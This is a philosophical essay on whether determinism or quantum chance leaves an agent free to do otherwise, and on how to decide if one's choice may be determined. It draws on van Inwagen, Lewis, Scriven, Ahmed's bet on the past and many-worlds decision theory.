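Nobody can calculate how long quantum chance takes to affect human affairs, but the weather alone suggests that the time is short. Rain makes people late, and if a couple gets home ten minutes late and conceives a child that night, it will almost certainly be a different child than if they had been on time, because a different sperm will reach the egg. If the weather a month from now is undetermined, then so, very probably, is the identity of most people who will be born next year, and of nearly everyone who will be alive in a century.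 Much else would be the same in all those futures, including the dates of eclipses and the fact that summer is warmer than winter.

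## Whether determinism or chance leaves an agent free to do otherwise

Suppose Ana never rings the laboratory. She spends an hour weighing the new job against her friends and her flat, and decides to leave. Nobody has threatened her, and she would have stayed if she had preferred to. It is harder to say whether she could have stayed with her preferences, her brain and the rest of the world exactly as they were.

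*Compatibilists* think that people can be free in a deterministic world, and *incompatibilists* think they can't. *Libertarians* are incompatibilists who think that people are free and that determinism is therefore false. In this debate, the word has nothing to do with politics.

### The consequence argument

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for incompatibilism, the *consequence argument*, in a book of 1983. Applied to Ana, it runs like this:

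1. If determinism is true, the state of the world a billion years ago and the laws of nature together entail that Ana leaves.
2. Nobody has ever had a choice about the state of the world a billion years ago.
3. Nobody has ever had a choice about the laws of nature.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody, including Ana, has ever had a choice about whether she leaves.

The argument appeals to the distant past because recent causes don't seem to threaten freedom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the football has started, he is thirsty and he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. These causes look like his reasons, so they are less disturbing than the idea that the state of the world in 1900 already entailed that he would get the beer.

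Van Inwagen's argument, like the sea-battle argument, moves from the past to the future, but Ockham's reply to the sea-battle argument doesn't work against it. Whether it was true yesterday that Ana would leave depends on what she does today, whereas the positions of particles a billion years ago are hard facts that don't depend on what she does. The argument is also not a form of fatalism, because van Inwagen can agree that Ana's hour of thinking produced her decision. He claims that she had no choice about how the thinking would go.

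### Whether "no choice" carries over

To get from the premises to the conclusion, van Inwagen needed the rule that if nobody has a choice about one thing, and nobody has a choice about whether it leads to a second, then nobody has a choice about the second. For example, nobody has a choice about whether a certain meteorite hits the Moon tonight, or about whether it makes a crater if it does, so nobody has a choice about the crater.

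*How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) sets out a counterexample to the rule that Thomas McKay and David Johnson found in 1996. If the rule is right, then when nobody has a choice about either of two truths, nobody has a choice about their both being true. Suppose Ana has a coin in her pocket and could toss it, but doesn't.

- The coin doesn't land heads. Nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads.
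- The coin doesn't land tails. Nobody has a choice about that either.
- The coin lands neither heads nor tails. Ana does have a choice about that, since she could toss it.

So the rule fails, though *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that this result is less secure than philosophers have assumed. It depends on how one understands "no choice" and on denying that there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. On Robert Stalnaker's theory of "what if" statements, either the coin would have landed heads if Ana had tossed it, or it would have landed tails. In the first case, she could have done something that would have led to heads.

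To repair the argument, van Inwagen redefined "no choice". He now calls a truth *untouchable* if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, had they done it, the truth might have been false. "The coin doesn't land heads" is not untouchable, because if Ana had tossed the coin it might have landed heads, so the counterexample no longer works.

The repaired argument can use a simpler rule, due to David Widerker: if something is untouchable, so is everything it entails. Suppose the past and the laws are untouchable, meaning they would have been just as they are whatever anybody had done. In a deterministic world they entail that Ana leaves, so she would still have left whatever anybody had done. Hausmann shows that this reasoning, and van Inwagen's own rule under the new definition, follow from standard principles for "what if" statements. Van Inwagen is less sure of the new rule than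 he once was of the old one, but the logic now looks sound. The remaining question is whether the laws and the past really are untouchable.

### Whether a law could have been false

In 1981 the American philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential objection to the premise about laws. In a deterministic world, if Ana had stayed, either the distant past or the laws would have been different. Lewis thought the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, when a small event that our laws forbid, perhaps a few extra nerve cells firing, would have led her to stay. He called such an event a "divergence miracle".

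This miracle would have happened before Ana's decision, and nothing she did would have caused it. Lewis therefore distinguished two abilities. The first, which nobody has, is the ability to do something that would itself break a law or cause a law-breaking event, such as throwing a stone faster than light. The second is the ability to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken beforehand. Lewis held that Ana has this weaker ability and that it is all she needs to be free to stay.

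This is a problem for the repaired argument, because the definition of "untouchable" doesn't mention causes. Whether a law is untouchable depends only on whether it might have been false if Ana had stayed, and on Lewis's account one law would have been. So if she was able to stay, the laws are not all untouchable. Van Inwagen could avoid this objection by claiming instead that nobody can *make* a law false, which hardly anyone would dispute. But Hausmann has argued that the original rule becomes invalid again if "no choice" is defined this way, by what explains what. A compatibilist therefore doesn't have to accept the argument, although it doesn't follow that Ana could have stayed.

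Incompatibilists find it incredible that the ability to stay at home should involve any kind of miracle. Van Inwagen says that a free person in Lewis's deterministic world would need the ability to perform miracles. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee rejects that charge but argues that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule out that people can perform miracles. Lewis thought that laws are only the best summary of everything that happens in the history of the universe, so they don't make anything happen, and Ana's decisions are among the facts they summarise.

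Beebee's remedy is a broadly conditional account of ability. Roughly, Ana is able to stay provided she would stay if she tried. Many incompatibilists reject such accounts. A man with a paralysing fear of flying might board the plane if he chose to, but he may be unable to make that choice. The dispute about laws thus becomes a dispute about what "able" means, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

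### Whether the past could have been different

One can also say that if Ana had stayed, the laws would have been the same but the world a billion years ago would have been different. The difference could have been extremely small, which makes this less absurd than it sounds.

The Bernoulli map, a chaotic rule that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, illustrates how small a difference in the past would be enough for someone to have acted otherwise. Suppose Ana leaves if the number is above one half tonight and stays if it is below. A difference of 0.4 tonight corresponds to a difference of less than a trillionth forty steps earlier. For her to have stayed, the number at that earlier time would have needed to differ only in its thirteenth decimal place.

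Loewer (2020), in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, thinks that Lewis's diagnosis was on the right track but that he relied on a defective account of "what if" statements. Loewer bases his replacement on the orderly start of the universe and on statistical mechanics, the physics that explains heat and disorder from the motions of particles. It is meant to explain why people can influence the future but apparently not the past. On an account of this kind, if Ana had stayed, last year's newspapers and the fossils in museums would have been the same, and the past would have differed only in microscopic details that nobody can observe or exploit. So the premise about the past is true of everything people normally have in mind when they accept it, but the argument needs it to be true of the complete physical state, and there it is false.

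This seems a better reply than Lewis's, because no law has to fail. But it implies that Ana's choice and some details of the distant past depend on each other, and many people will say that nobody's abilities can extend that far, however small the details.

Carl Hoefer and Jenann Ismael make a related point about the direction of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the deterministic theories known to physicists work in both directions. Together with the laws, the state of the world tonight, with Ana packing, entails its state a billion years ago, just as the earlier state entails the later one. Nothing in these theories marks the past as fixed or gives it a special power over the present. One can therefore think of all the parts of a deterministic world as helping to determine each other, including the part that contains Ana's decision.

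This undermines the picture of people as puppets controlled from the beginning of time. But it doesn't by itself refute van Inwagen, who needs only the claim that nobody has a choice about the past. The existence of a fossil tooth may entail that a shark once lived, but the person who owns it has no say in whether the shark lived. Hoefer and Ismael need something like Loewer's account to show that Ana's relation to the microscopic past is different.

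### Whether options can be open to an agent but not to her atoms

The philosopher Christian List argues that even if physics is deterministic, that does not settle what people can do. According to *Problem of Free Will in Determinism and Indeterminism* (2026), he treats free will as a feature of agents that consists of having intentions, having alternatives and controlling what one does. A description of Ana as an agent includes her beliefs, desires and options, but not her atoms. Many arrangements of atoms fit that description, and some lead her to leave while others lead her to stay.

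The Bernoulli map again provides a simple model. Call a number "low" if it is below one half and "high" otherwise. The map takes 0.1 to 0.2, which is low, and 0.3 to 0.6, which is high. So a low number can be followed by a low or a high one, even though each exact number has only one successor. List regards this sort of openness as real and not as mere ignorance, because the best explanations of what people do refer to their options and not their atoms.

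An incompatibilist can answer that Ana's atoms have only one actual arrangement, and that the question is what *she* could have done, not what someone who fits the same description might do. Widerker's rule applies at any level. If the past and the laws are untouchable, and they entail the arrangement of Ana's atoms, which entails that she leaves, then her leaving is untouchable too. List would have to reject a premise, as Lewis and Loewer do.

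The definition also seems too permissive. Someone who describes a die only by its size and weight can call all six results possible, but the die doesn't choose between them. List's account therefore has to rely mostly on control. Kokko, in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, makes a similar complaint about the view, which List calls "compatibilist libertarianism". If agents need openness at their own level, List has to explain why an open choice isn't just luck.

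### Whether the argument still matters

If determinism is false, the consequence argument does not show that Ana is unable to do otherwise. Potter and colleagues think philosophers should not start from determinism, because physics gives no good evidence for it, either for the universe as a whole or for everyday objects. They also reject a popular compromise they call "determinism-plus-randomness", in which a random quantum event occasionally interrupts a deterministic brain. Like Del Santo and Gisin, they think physical states are never perfectly definite, so the future of any chaotic system is underdetermined.

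Attempts to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there have been called "Las Vegas arguments." Arguments from decoherence fail because decoherence doesn't determine which result occurs, and arguments from averaging fail for chaotic systems.

These are good replies to anyone who thinks determinism about everyday objects is established. *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008), Conway and Kochen's later paper on that theorem, likewise finds no remaining evidence for determinism, although it accepts that determinism is consistent. But a lack of evidence for determinism isn't evidence against it. Potter and colleagues conclude from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that particles have no exact states, but this assumes that pilot-wave theory is false. Many worlds also remains possible, so the consequence argument still matters.

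They are right, however, that chance would leave another question, which they put as "where does the control come from?"

### Replaying the decision

Van Inwagen thinks that chance does not help freedom either. In his *rollback argument*, a woman called Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth. God then returns the universe to its state a minute before her decision and lets it run again, hundreds of times. If her decision is undetermined, she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and the proportion of lies settles toward some value. After 726 replays, van Inwagen says, nobody could avoid the impression that the outcome of the 727th will be a matter of chance alone.

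Suppose God replays Ana's decision a thousand times. In a deterministic world she leaves every time. If she has a 57 per cent chance of leaving, she leaves about 570 times, and the list of her decisions looks like the results from a magnet that sends 57 per cent of atoms up. The *luck objection* is that if nothing about Ana differs between the replays in which she leaves and those in which she stays, the difference seems to be luck. According to *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, van Inwagen accepts "mysterianism" because he despairs of solving this problem. He still believes that people are free, but cannot see how.

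*A New Role for Rollbacks* uses the same device to argue that fixed odds take away the ability to do otherwise. If Ana has a 57 per cent chance of leaving, the probability that she leaves in fewer than 450 of the thousand replays is less than one in ten trillion. So each decision could go either way, but the overall proportion is almost fixed. Goff similarly argues in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* that if physics fixes a 90 per cent chance that he will water a dragon tree, this constrains him no less than determinism would. That is an overstatement, since he may still leave the tree dry on any one occasion. But fixed odds are a serious problem for libertarians who want the choice to be entirely up to the agent and also want physics to supply the odds.

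### Libertarian replies

The American philosopher Robert Kane answered that the luck objection treats control as the power to guarantee an outcome in advance, which is only one kind of control. Libertarians already believe that no one has that power over a free choice. Kane concentrated on "self-forming actions", in which someone is torn between competing motives. On his account, Ana makes an effort to choose the job and an effort to choose her friends, and chance affects which effort succeeds. Either way, she does something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts. Similarly, a darts player whose hand trembles at random may miss, but if she hits the bullseye, hitting it is still something she did.

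This explains why leaving would be Ana's own act and why staying would be too. It doesn't explain why she left *rather than* stayed, which critics say is what she needs to control. McCall and Lowe reply that van Inwagen is wrong to place all the indeterminism in the single event of Alice's choice, and they treat deliberation as an extended process that is undetermined as it goes along. Levy, in *Bad luck once again*, answers that the luck objection works just as well against a process, because the agent's reasons still cannot explain the outcome. That seems right, since God could rewind to the start of the deliberation instead of the end.

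According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Randolph Clarke argues that chance reduces control only if it comes between an attempt and its result. A random tremor between aiming and throwing reduces a player's control of the dart, but randomness in how she came to choose a target does not. On this view, chance in a decision can be harmless, but whether it can be of any benefit is a separate question.

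Potter (2025), *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, includes a chapter, written with Kevin Mitchell, which claims that chance can benefit an agent. It quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who said he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him "leap into the garden and eat a slug". Potter and Mitchell reply that this is the wrong model, because brains don't run deterministically until a random event upsets them. The brain's parts are noisy all the time, and the low-level laws leave many futures possible. The organisation of a living thing then narrows these down, so an animal can make what it wants happen without controlling every molecule. In much the same way, a computer program constrains where the electrons go without breaking any law of physics. Natural selection has favoured animals that narrow down the possibilities well, which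 could not have happened if their behaviour were simply random.

Potter and Mitchell also reject van Inwagen's assumption that each option has a fixed objective probability before Ana finishes thinking, because she works out her decision in real time. This is the weakest part of their reply. If a collapse theory is true, the complete state of Ana's brain and surroundings at the start of the hour sets the odds for how it will end, even if nobody could calculate them. They would have to show that her thinking is more than the process those odds describe.

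Clark (2025), in *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, accepts that living things have real causal powers but denies that chance makes how they use those powers any more up to them. On Potter and Mitchell's own account, control appears when the organism constrains the noise. Clark also asks why anyone would want the power to choose something other than what her character, desires and deliberation lead her to choose. Such a power would make it harder to see the choice as hers.

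Clark's argument succeeds against the claim that chance adds control. If Ana controls her decision by keeping noise from disrupting it, a brain without noise would give her at least as much control. A libertarian can still value chance for the alternatives it leaves open. Chance has this value only if a determined person lacks alternatives, so the libertarian's case depends on whether the consequence argument succeeds and whether freedom requires alternatives at all.

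The philosopher Harry Frankfurt constructed cases in which a person seems responsible for a decision despite being unable to decide otherwise. Suppose Ana's brother has secretly installed a device that would make her decide to leave if she showed any sign of deciding to stay. Ana decides for herself to leave, and the device never operates. She couldn't have decided to stay, but the decision and the responsibility for it still seem to be hers. Van Inwagen concedes that such cases weaken the link between responsibility and alternatives, but he denies that they show free will is possible in a deterministic world, because the decision itself would still follow from the past and the laws of nature.

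### Ana's two ways of deciding

Ana might decide at her kitchen table or let the atom decide for her. What would happen if God replayed either one depends on which theory of quantum mechanics is true:

| Theory | Replays of the atom's flight | Replays of the hour at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot-wave theory | The same result every time | The same decision every time |
| Collapse theories | Up about half the time | Varies only if noise in her brain can tip the balance |
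| Many worlds | Both results every time | Perhaps both decisions every time, with unequal weights |

If she uses the atom and a collapse theory is true, whether she leaves is undetermined until after the atom has reached the detector. But she has less control over it than she would have at the table. She controls which rule she adopts, whether she rings the laboratory and whether she keeps her word when it rings back, but the result itself is a matter of chance. By Clarke's test, she would have lost control if she had been trying to leave, but she was trying to hand the choice over and succeeded.

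*Problem of Free Will in Determinism and Indeterminism* describes a similar arrangement. An atom emits a photon in a random direction, and an observer in the dark presses a button if she sees a flash. If her eye is a metre away and its pupil is seven millimetres wide, the photon has about a three in a million chance of entering it. The paper uses the example to argue for the possibility of an indeterminism that isn't mere chance. The example shows that one quantum event can trigger a human act, but the act is then just as much a matter of chance as the photon's direction.

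The result at the table would depend much more on Ana, because noise in her brain could tip the decision only if her reasons were closely balanced. We would not think her less free for choosing a plainly better job in nearly every replay, just as we do not think a woman unfree because she would leave a burning house every time.

Experiments on the timing of movements fit this picture. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and found that electrical activity in their brains began to build up several hundred milliseconds before they reported deciding. Many took this to show that the brain decides before the person does. Aaron Schurger and colleagues later proposed that the build-up may be an average of random fluctuations that happen to reach the threshold for moving. Rome (2025), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, notes that the build-up doesn't appear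 before more meaningful decisions. People in Libet's experiment had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so noise could determine the moment. Ana has reasons both to leave and to stay. If noise tips the balance, she will still act for reasons of her own, but she will have no reason for doing one rather than the other.

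## How to decide when your choice may be determined

Ana has to answer the job offer, and nobody can tell her whether her answer is already determined. Physics and the arguments about free will leave both possibilities open. The practical question is whether she should go about deciding any differently if her answer is determined.

### The idle argument

According to one ancient argument, she needn't bother. Cicero, in *On Fate*, gives the example of a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he won't, whether or not he calls one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the "idle argument" because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero adds that it works just as well without the word "fate", if it starts from the assumption that "You will recover"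 has always been true or always been false.

Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, but he denied that this makes our actions pointless. He accepted that some things are fated whatever we do, and Socrates' death on a certain day might be one of them. But it can't be fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", and the wrestler Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus said that calling the doctor is just as much fated as recovering.

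Even if it is determined that a patient will recover, it does not follow that he would recover without a doctor. Suppose that 90 out of 100 patients who call a doctor recover, but only 40 out of 100 equally sick patients recover without one. Even if the past determined what happened to all 200 people, doctors would still have saved about 50 of them.

This refutes the idle argument, but it doesn't settle every worry about fate. Carneades, who later led Plato's school, preferred to argue that if earlier causes bind everything together, then nothing is in our power. His argument is a forerunner of the consequence argument, and it doesn't imply that doctors are useless. Chrysippus compared a person to a roller, which needs a push to start but then rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, things outside Ana prompt her to decide, but what she decides depends on what she is like.

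### Whether deliberation needs an undetermined choice

The American philosopher Richard Taylor argued in the opposite direction, from the fact that people deliberate to the falsity of determinism. Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, sets it out like this:

1. People do deliberate about their own future actions.
2. Nobody can deliberate about an action that could be known in advance.
3. In a deterministic world, every action could be known in advance.
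4. So the world isn't deterministic.

The claim that knowledge rules out deliberation is partly right. Once Ana knows that she will leave, she has nothing left to decide. But this holds only if the knowledge is her own. If her brother knows her well enough to be sure that she will leave, she can still spend an hour making up her mind. And knowing that determinism is true wouldn't be enough for Ana to know what she will do.

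Peter van Inwagen's version is that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing that it is possible for her to do it. A determinist who deliberates would therefore contradict herself. He imagines a person in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but has no idea which. She can wonder which handle to try, but she can't deliberate about which door to leave by. A determinist seems to be in the same position, since she thinks all her options but one are closed and doesn't know which one is open.

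In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan finds it undeniable that people who deliberate presume they are free to take any of several options, but he doubts that they must also believe the options are undetermined. A common proposal is that the options only have to be open as far as the person knows, meaning that nothing she believes rules any of them out. The example of the two doors shows that this isn't quite enough, because she must also believe that what she does will depend on what she decides.

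Because of that second requirement, the doors are a poor model of determinism. A locked door stops someone who has already chosen it, whereas under determinism Ana would still stay if she decided to. Determinism implies only that there is one decision she won't reach.

*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (2020) uses the philosopher Derk Pereboom's definition of deliberation as an active attempt to figure out what to do from among incompatible alternatives. To deliberate rationally, you must also have consistent relevant beliefs. You can consistently believe that your decision is determined, that you don't know what it will be, and that you will do what you decide.

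Manipulation is a harder case. Suppose Ana learns that a neuroscientist adjusted her brain last night to make sure she would choose the option he prefers, but she can't find out which option that is. The paper maintains that Ana can still deliberate rationally. That seems right if the adjustment works through her weighing of reasons, although she would have grounds to distrust how those reasons strike her. If a device were going to move her body whatever she concluded, her deliberation would have no effect on what she did.

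### The program that could have castled

Daniel Dennett uses computer chess to explain what an "option" might mean in a deterministic world. In his example, two chess programs play each other on an ordinary computer. Any "random" numbers they use come from a fixed calculation, so restarting the machine from exactly the same state reproduces every move. In one game, a program doesn't castle (a move that shifts the king towards a rook for safety) and loses. Could it have castled?

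A chess program that was determined to lose a game without castling would never castle in an exact replay. But a programmer who wants to improve it wants to know whether it would castle under slightly different conditions. She might change the random numbers a little, or let the program search for another second, and find that it now castles in most of the games. Another program might have lost the same game because nobody had written the instructions for castling, and no small change of this kind would make it castle. Both programs were determined not to castle, but the first could have castled in the sense that matters to the programmer.

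A chess program typically works by listing the legal moves, looking ahead at the likely replies, scoring each move and playing the one with the best score. The list includes moves that the program is determined not to play. The programmer can't leave these out to save time, because the program chooses its move by scoring the alternatives. Similarly, Ana has to treat staying as an option, because her comparison of the two lives is part of what determines which one she will have.

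Van Inwagen could fairly object that this describes what the program does in *similar* situations, while he was asking about this exact one. The program's behavior doesn't answer his question, but it does show that a chooser can have a list of options, and good reason to go through it, even if the laws of nature determine the choice.

### Defying the forecast

Taylor also assumed that determinism would make our actions knowable beforehand. Scriven (1965) attacked that assumption in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, and Ismael (2019) gives a simple version of the problem in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. A box with a red light and a green light can be wired, using ordinary deterministic electronics, to flash red when somebody enters the prediction "green" and green when somebody enters "red". If Laplace's demon has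 to enter its prediction of what the box will do, either answer will be wrong.

The demon is in the same position as the predicting machine whose lamp made each of its answers wrong, because its own answer helps cause the flash. Somebody who knew the demon was about to enter "green" could correctly predict red, as long as she kept her prediction to herself.

Ismael adds that no predictor inside the world could have the information Laplace imagined. In Newton's physics, no list of past events is enough, because a body not on the list could always change the result. The predictor would also have to know that the list was complete. In special relativity, the predictor would need to know about light that hasn't reached it yet, like the starlight that kept Mary outside.

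An announced forecast can still be right. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes allow for the effect of the poll. Suppose 56 per cent of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that she loses half a point for every point by which a forecast puts her above 50, because some supporters think she is safe. If the forecast is 56, she loses three points and gets 53. If it is 54, she loses two and gets 54. Scriven pointed out that this method fails if people react suddenly. If a tenth of all voters desert her as soon as a forecast has her winning, any such forecast leaves her with 46 per cent, and any other leaves her with 56. No forecast can then be right, and the box has the same problem.

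Scriven proposed an experiment on himself to test whether a person can behave like the box and defy a prediction even from a psychologist who knows everything about him. Somebody announces that Scriven will turn his head left, or right, and he does the opposite. The announcer may only be guessing, but each guess has one chance in two of matching what the all-knowing psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven will almost certainly have defied at least one prediction that the psychologist would have made.

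Scriven also wanted to prove the stronger claim that even a secret prediction must fail against a rational person who is bent on falsifying it, has the predictor's data and can do the same calculations. He argued that if the data implied she would choose the job, she would work that out and turn it down, so the data can't imply a true prediction. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes both people have enough time to finish their calculations. She has to copy the predictor's calculation, and he has to calculate what she will do, including her copying. Each needs more time than the other, so they can't both finish. Announcing the prediction removes this problem because she no longer has to calculate it.

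Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks that all this shows nothing about determinism, only the obvious fact that you can't predict something while acting to disprove your own prediction. The point about determinism is correct, and Scriven didn't think he had refuted determinism either. He held that one could in principle explain afterwards exactly why a person defied the forecast. He also held that we should give up the idea that determinism implies total predictability, an idea Taylor's argument depends on.

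Ismael gives Ana a more useful lesson by comparing a decision to a machine's answer to the question "What answer are you about to display?" Whatever the machine displays will be correct. Likewise, whatever Ana decides, it will be true that she was going to decide it, so she doesn't need evidence about herself to avoid being wrong about what she will decide. Waiting to see what she will decide won't help, because there is nothing to see until she decides. Evidence matters more when she predicts whether she will stick to her decision. Ismael can be nearly certain of raising a hand after deciding to, but less certain of exercising for a month.

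### A bet on the distant past

So far, a determinist can make up her mind exactly as anyone else does. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case called Betting on the Past, where this is much less clear. *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents it as a bet between two friends, but Ana can take the bet herself.

Suppose a woman is sure that determinism is true. She must take one of two bets on a proposition, P, by raising her hand for Bet 1 or lowering it for Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on 25 December, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

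| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | Wins £10 | Loses £1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | Wins £1 | Loses £10 |

Bet 1 is £9 better whether P is true or false. Nothing she does now can affect what the world was like in 10 million BC, so it seems she should take Bet 1. But she knows before she chooses that if she raises her hand, then the past determined that she would raise it, P is false and she loses £1, and that if she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins £1.

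Under *evidential decision theory*, people should judge each act by how well things are likely to go given that they do it. Bet 1 is then worth −£1 and Bet 2 is worth £1, so Ana should take Bet 2. Under *causal decision theory*, people should judge an act by what it would bring about. If Ana thinks P is as likely as not, Bet 1 is then worth half of £10 minus half of £1, or £4.50, and Bet 2 is worth −£4.50. Bet 1 is worth £9 more than Bet 2 whatever probability she gives P.

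The idle argument also compared two acts under each possible fate, but Chrysippus's reply doesn't help here. The doctor brings about the patient's recovery, so it is false that the patient would recover either way. But Ana's bet did not bring about the state of the world in 10 million BC, so Bet 1 really does pay more in either column of the table.

Causal theorists usually rely on Lewis's account of "what if" statements, which keeps the distant past the same by supposing that a law of nature fails (a "divergence miracle"). On this account, if Ana is determined to lower her hand, then had she raised it, P would still have been true and she would have won £10, but only because a law had failed. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 is in effect a bet that the laws are about to break, and Ana is certain that they aren't. If she is right, she would lose £1 to a bookmaker every time she raised her hand.

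Two of the four results in the table can't happen, so a natural reply is that she should cross them out and compare losing £1 with winning £1. That is good advice, but Ahmed argues that a causal theorist isn't entitled to give it. On Lewis's account, if she did what she isn't going to do, she would get one of the crossed-out results, and causal decision theory has to count them.

Another reply is that Ana does affect the past, because a cause is whatever a free agent could use to control something else. Ahmed answers that every human action would then influence millions of years of history, and that such a theory is no longer about causation.

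Dropping determinism doesn't help much. Ahmed changes the payoffs so that the first bet wins £3 or loses £1 and the second wins £1 or loses £3. He then supposes that the laws link the past to her choice only probabilistically, so that the first bet wins for 20 per cent of the people who take it and the second for 80 per cent. The first is still £2 better than the second whether the bets win or lose, but people who take it lose 20p on average, while people who take the second gain 20p.

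The case resembles an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put £1 million in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone. An open box beside it holds £1,000. Causal theorists take both boxes, because the £1 million is either already in the closed box or not. Many thoughtful people agree with them, but everyone Ahmed had asked about the bet on the past, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. He says that plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, but only a "space cadet" would believe in a perfect predictor.

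In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, the philosopher Adam Elga sharpens the difficulty with two questions. First, if you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of some deterministic theory, must you say yes when asked whether it is true? Second, must you take both boxes in Newcomb's problem? Causal decision theorists want to answer yes to both.

Lewis's account gets the question about the theory wrong. Suppose Ana is 95 per cent sure that the theory is true, and thinks that if it is, it is equally likely to determine her to say "yes" or "no". If the theory is true and determines her to say "yes", that answer will be true, which gives "yes" a 47.5 per cent chance of being true. But if she had said "no" in that same case, a law would have failed, the theory would have been false, and "no" would have been true. So "no" gets the same 47.5 per cent, plus the 5 per cent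 chance that the theory is false. The account therefore favours denying a theory that she is almost sure is true. According to Fusco, Elga's challenge is that no way of supposing that one acts differently can both avoid this result and still recommend two boxes when the payoffs depend on the same laws.

Most causal theorists who have replied to Ahmed blame the account of "what if" statements, not the idea of choosing by consequences. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either adding impossible worlds to the account or describing the bets in terms that refer rigidly to the actual laws. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) offers an account on which neither the laws nor the early universe would have been different if you had chosen otherwise.

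A simpler repair is to accept that the past would have been different had Ana chosen differently. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* notes that a causal theory based on the philosopher Cian Dorr's view of "what if" statements recommends Bet 2. Ahmed would reply that such a theory no longer deserves the name "causal". He may be right, but Ana would lose only the label. The repair also fits Loewer's reply to the consequence argument, which says that microscopic details of the distant past would have been different had she stayed. It would be odd to rely on that dependence to defend her freedom but ignore it when she bets.

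*Can you control the past?* gives an example that doesn't involve the past. Two perfect copies of a deterministic program, running far apart on the same inputs, must each either cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But the copies will certainly make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they betray. The essay concludes that you can "control" events you don't cause. "Control" is a strong word, but the example makes it harder to dismiss the bet as a trick that depends on the past.

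Ahmed has since suggested that people picture a decision as a choice between roads that were always separate, rather than as a fork in a single road. For nearly every real choice, the picture makes no difference. If Ana takes the job, the past differs from what it would otherwise have been only in details too small for anyone to care about. The picture matters only when somebody makes her payoff depend on those details.

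### When every outcome happens

The idle argument takes a new form if the many-worlds interpretation is true. Some future versions of the sick man will recover and others won't, whether or not he calls a doctor, so paying for one seems pointless.

Price (2008) raises the general problem in a footnote in *Decisions, Decisions*. Whenever someone forms an intention, there is a small chance that something will thwart it. In the many-worlds interpretation, something does thwart it in some branch. So whether Ana decides to leave or to stay, she will have successors who leave and successors who stay. Price objects that she can't make an effective choice between alternatives, not that her choice is determined. He calls this "a new kind of argument for fatalism".

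Stoica (2024), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, replies to a similar complaint from Gisin, who objects that if every possibility comes about, then so do all our possible choices, and no freedom is left. Stoica answers that not everything imaginable happens. Only what the quantum state contains can happen, and this depends on what the person is like. When a woman called Alice chooses a drink, the state has the form

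*a* (Alice wants coffee, Alice drinks coffee) + *b* (Alice wants tea, Alice drinks tea)

If she wants only coffee, *b* is zero and no Alice drinks tea. If she is torn between coffee and tea, both parts exist, but in each she drinks what she wants there.

We can't expect *b* to be exactly zero, given the small failures that Price describes, but a choice can make it very small. Suppose that if Ana decides to leave, branches with 98 per cent of the weight have her leaving, and that if she decides to stay, only 3 per cent do. Her decision then moves 95 per cent of the weight from one life to the other, even though both lives exist in either case. Wallace's theory of rational choice, which builds on Deutsch's betting argument, treats decisions this way. Each act leads to a whole quantum state, and acts differ in how much weight that state gives to each outcome.

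The Schrödinger equation determines those weights, including the weight of the branches in which Ana makes each resolution. This is ordinary determinism again, and Chrysippus's answer applies because the weights come about through her thinking.

Stoica argues that many worlds gives people more freedom than one world, because Alice can have both drinks if she wants them. He admits that the Alice in each world gets only one, which seems to take away most of the benefit. He also speculates that some details of the early universe were not fixed at the time, and that people's choices now fix them. The many-worlds interpretation does not require this.

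The appeal to weight works only if we should care about weight, and Price doubts that we should. If there is only one world, he says, we ignore an unlikely disaster because we are confident that nobody will suffer it. If there are many worlds, somebody will suffer it, and a small weight doesn't make their pain less real.

Price imagines that a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. He accepts the small risk. Then he learns that they will really copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs at all. He is now much less willing. It doesn't reassure him to hear that the other ward is in another branch, with very low weight.

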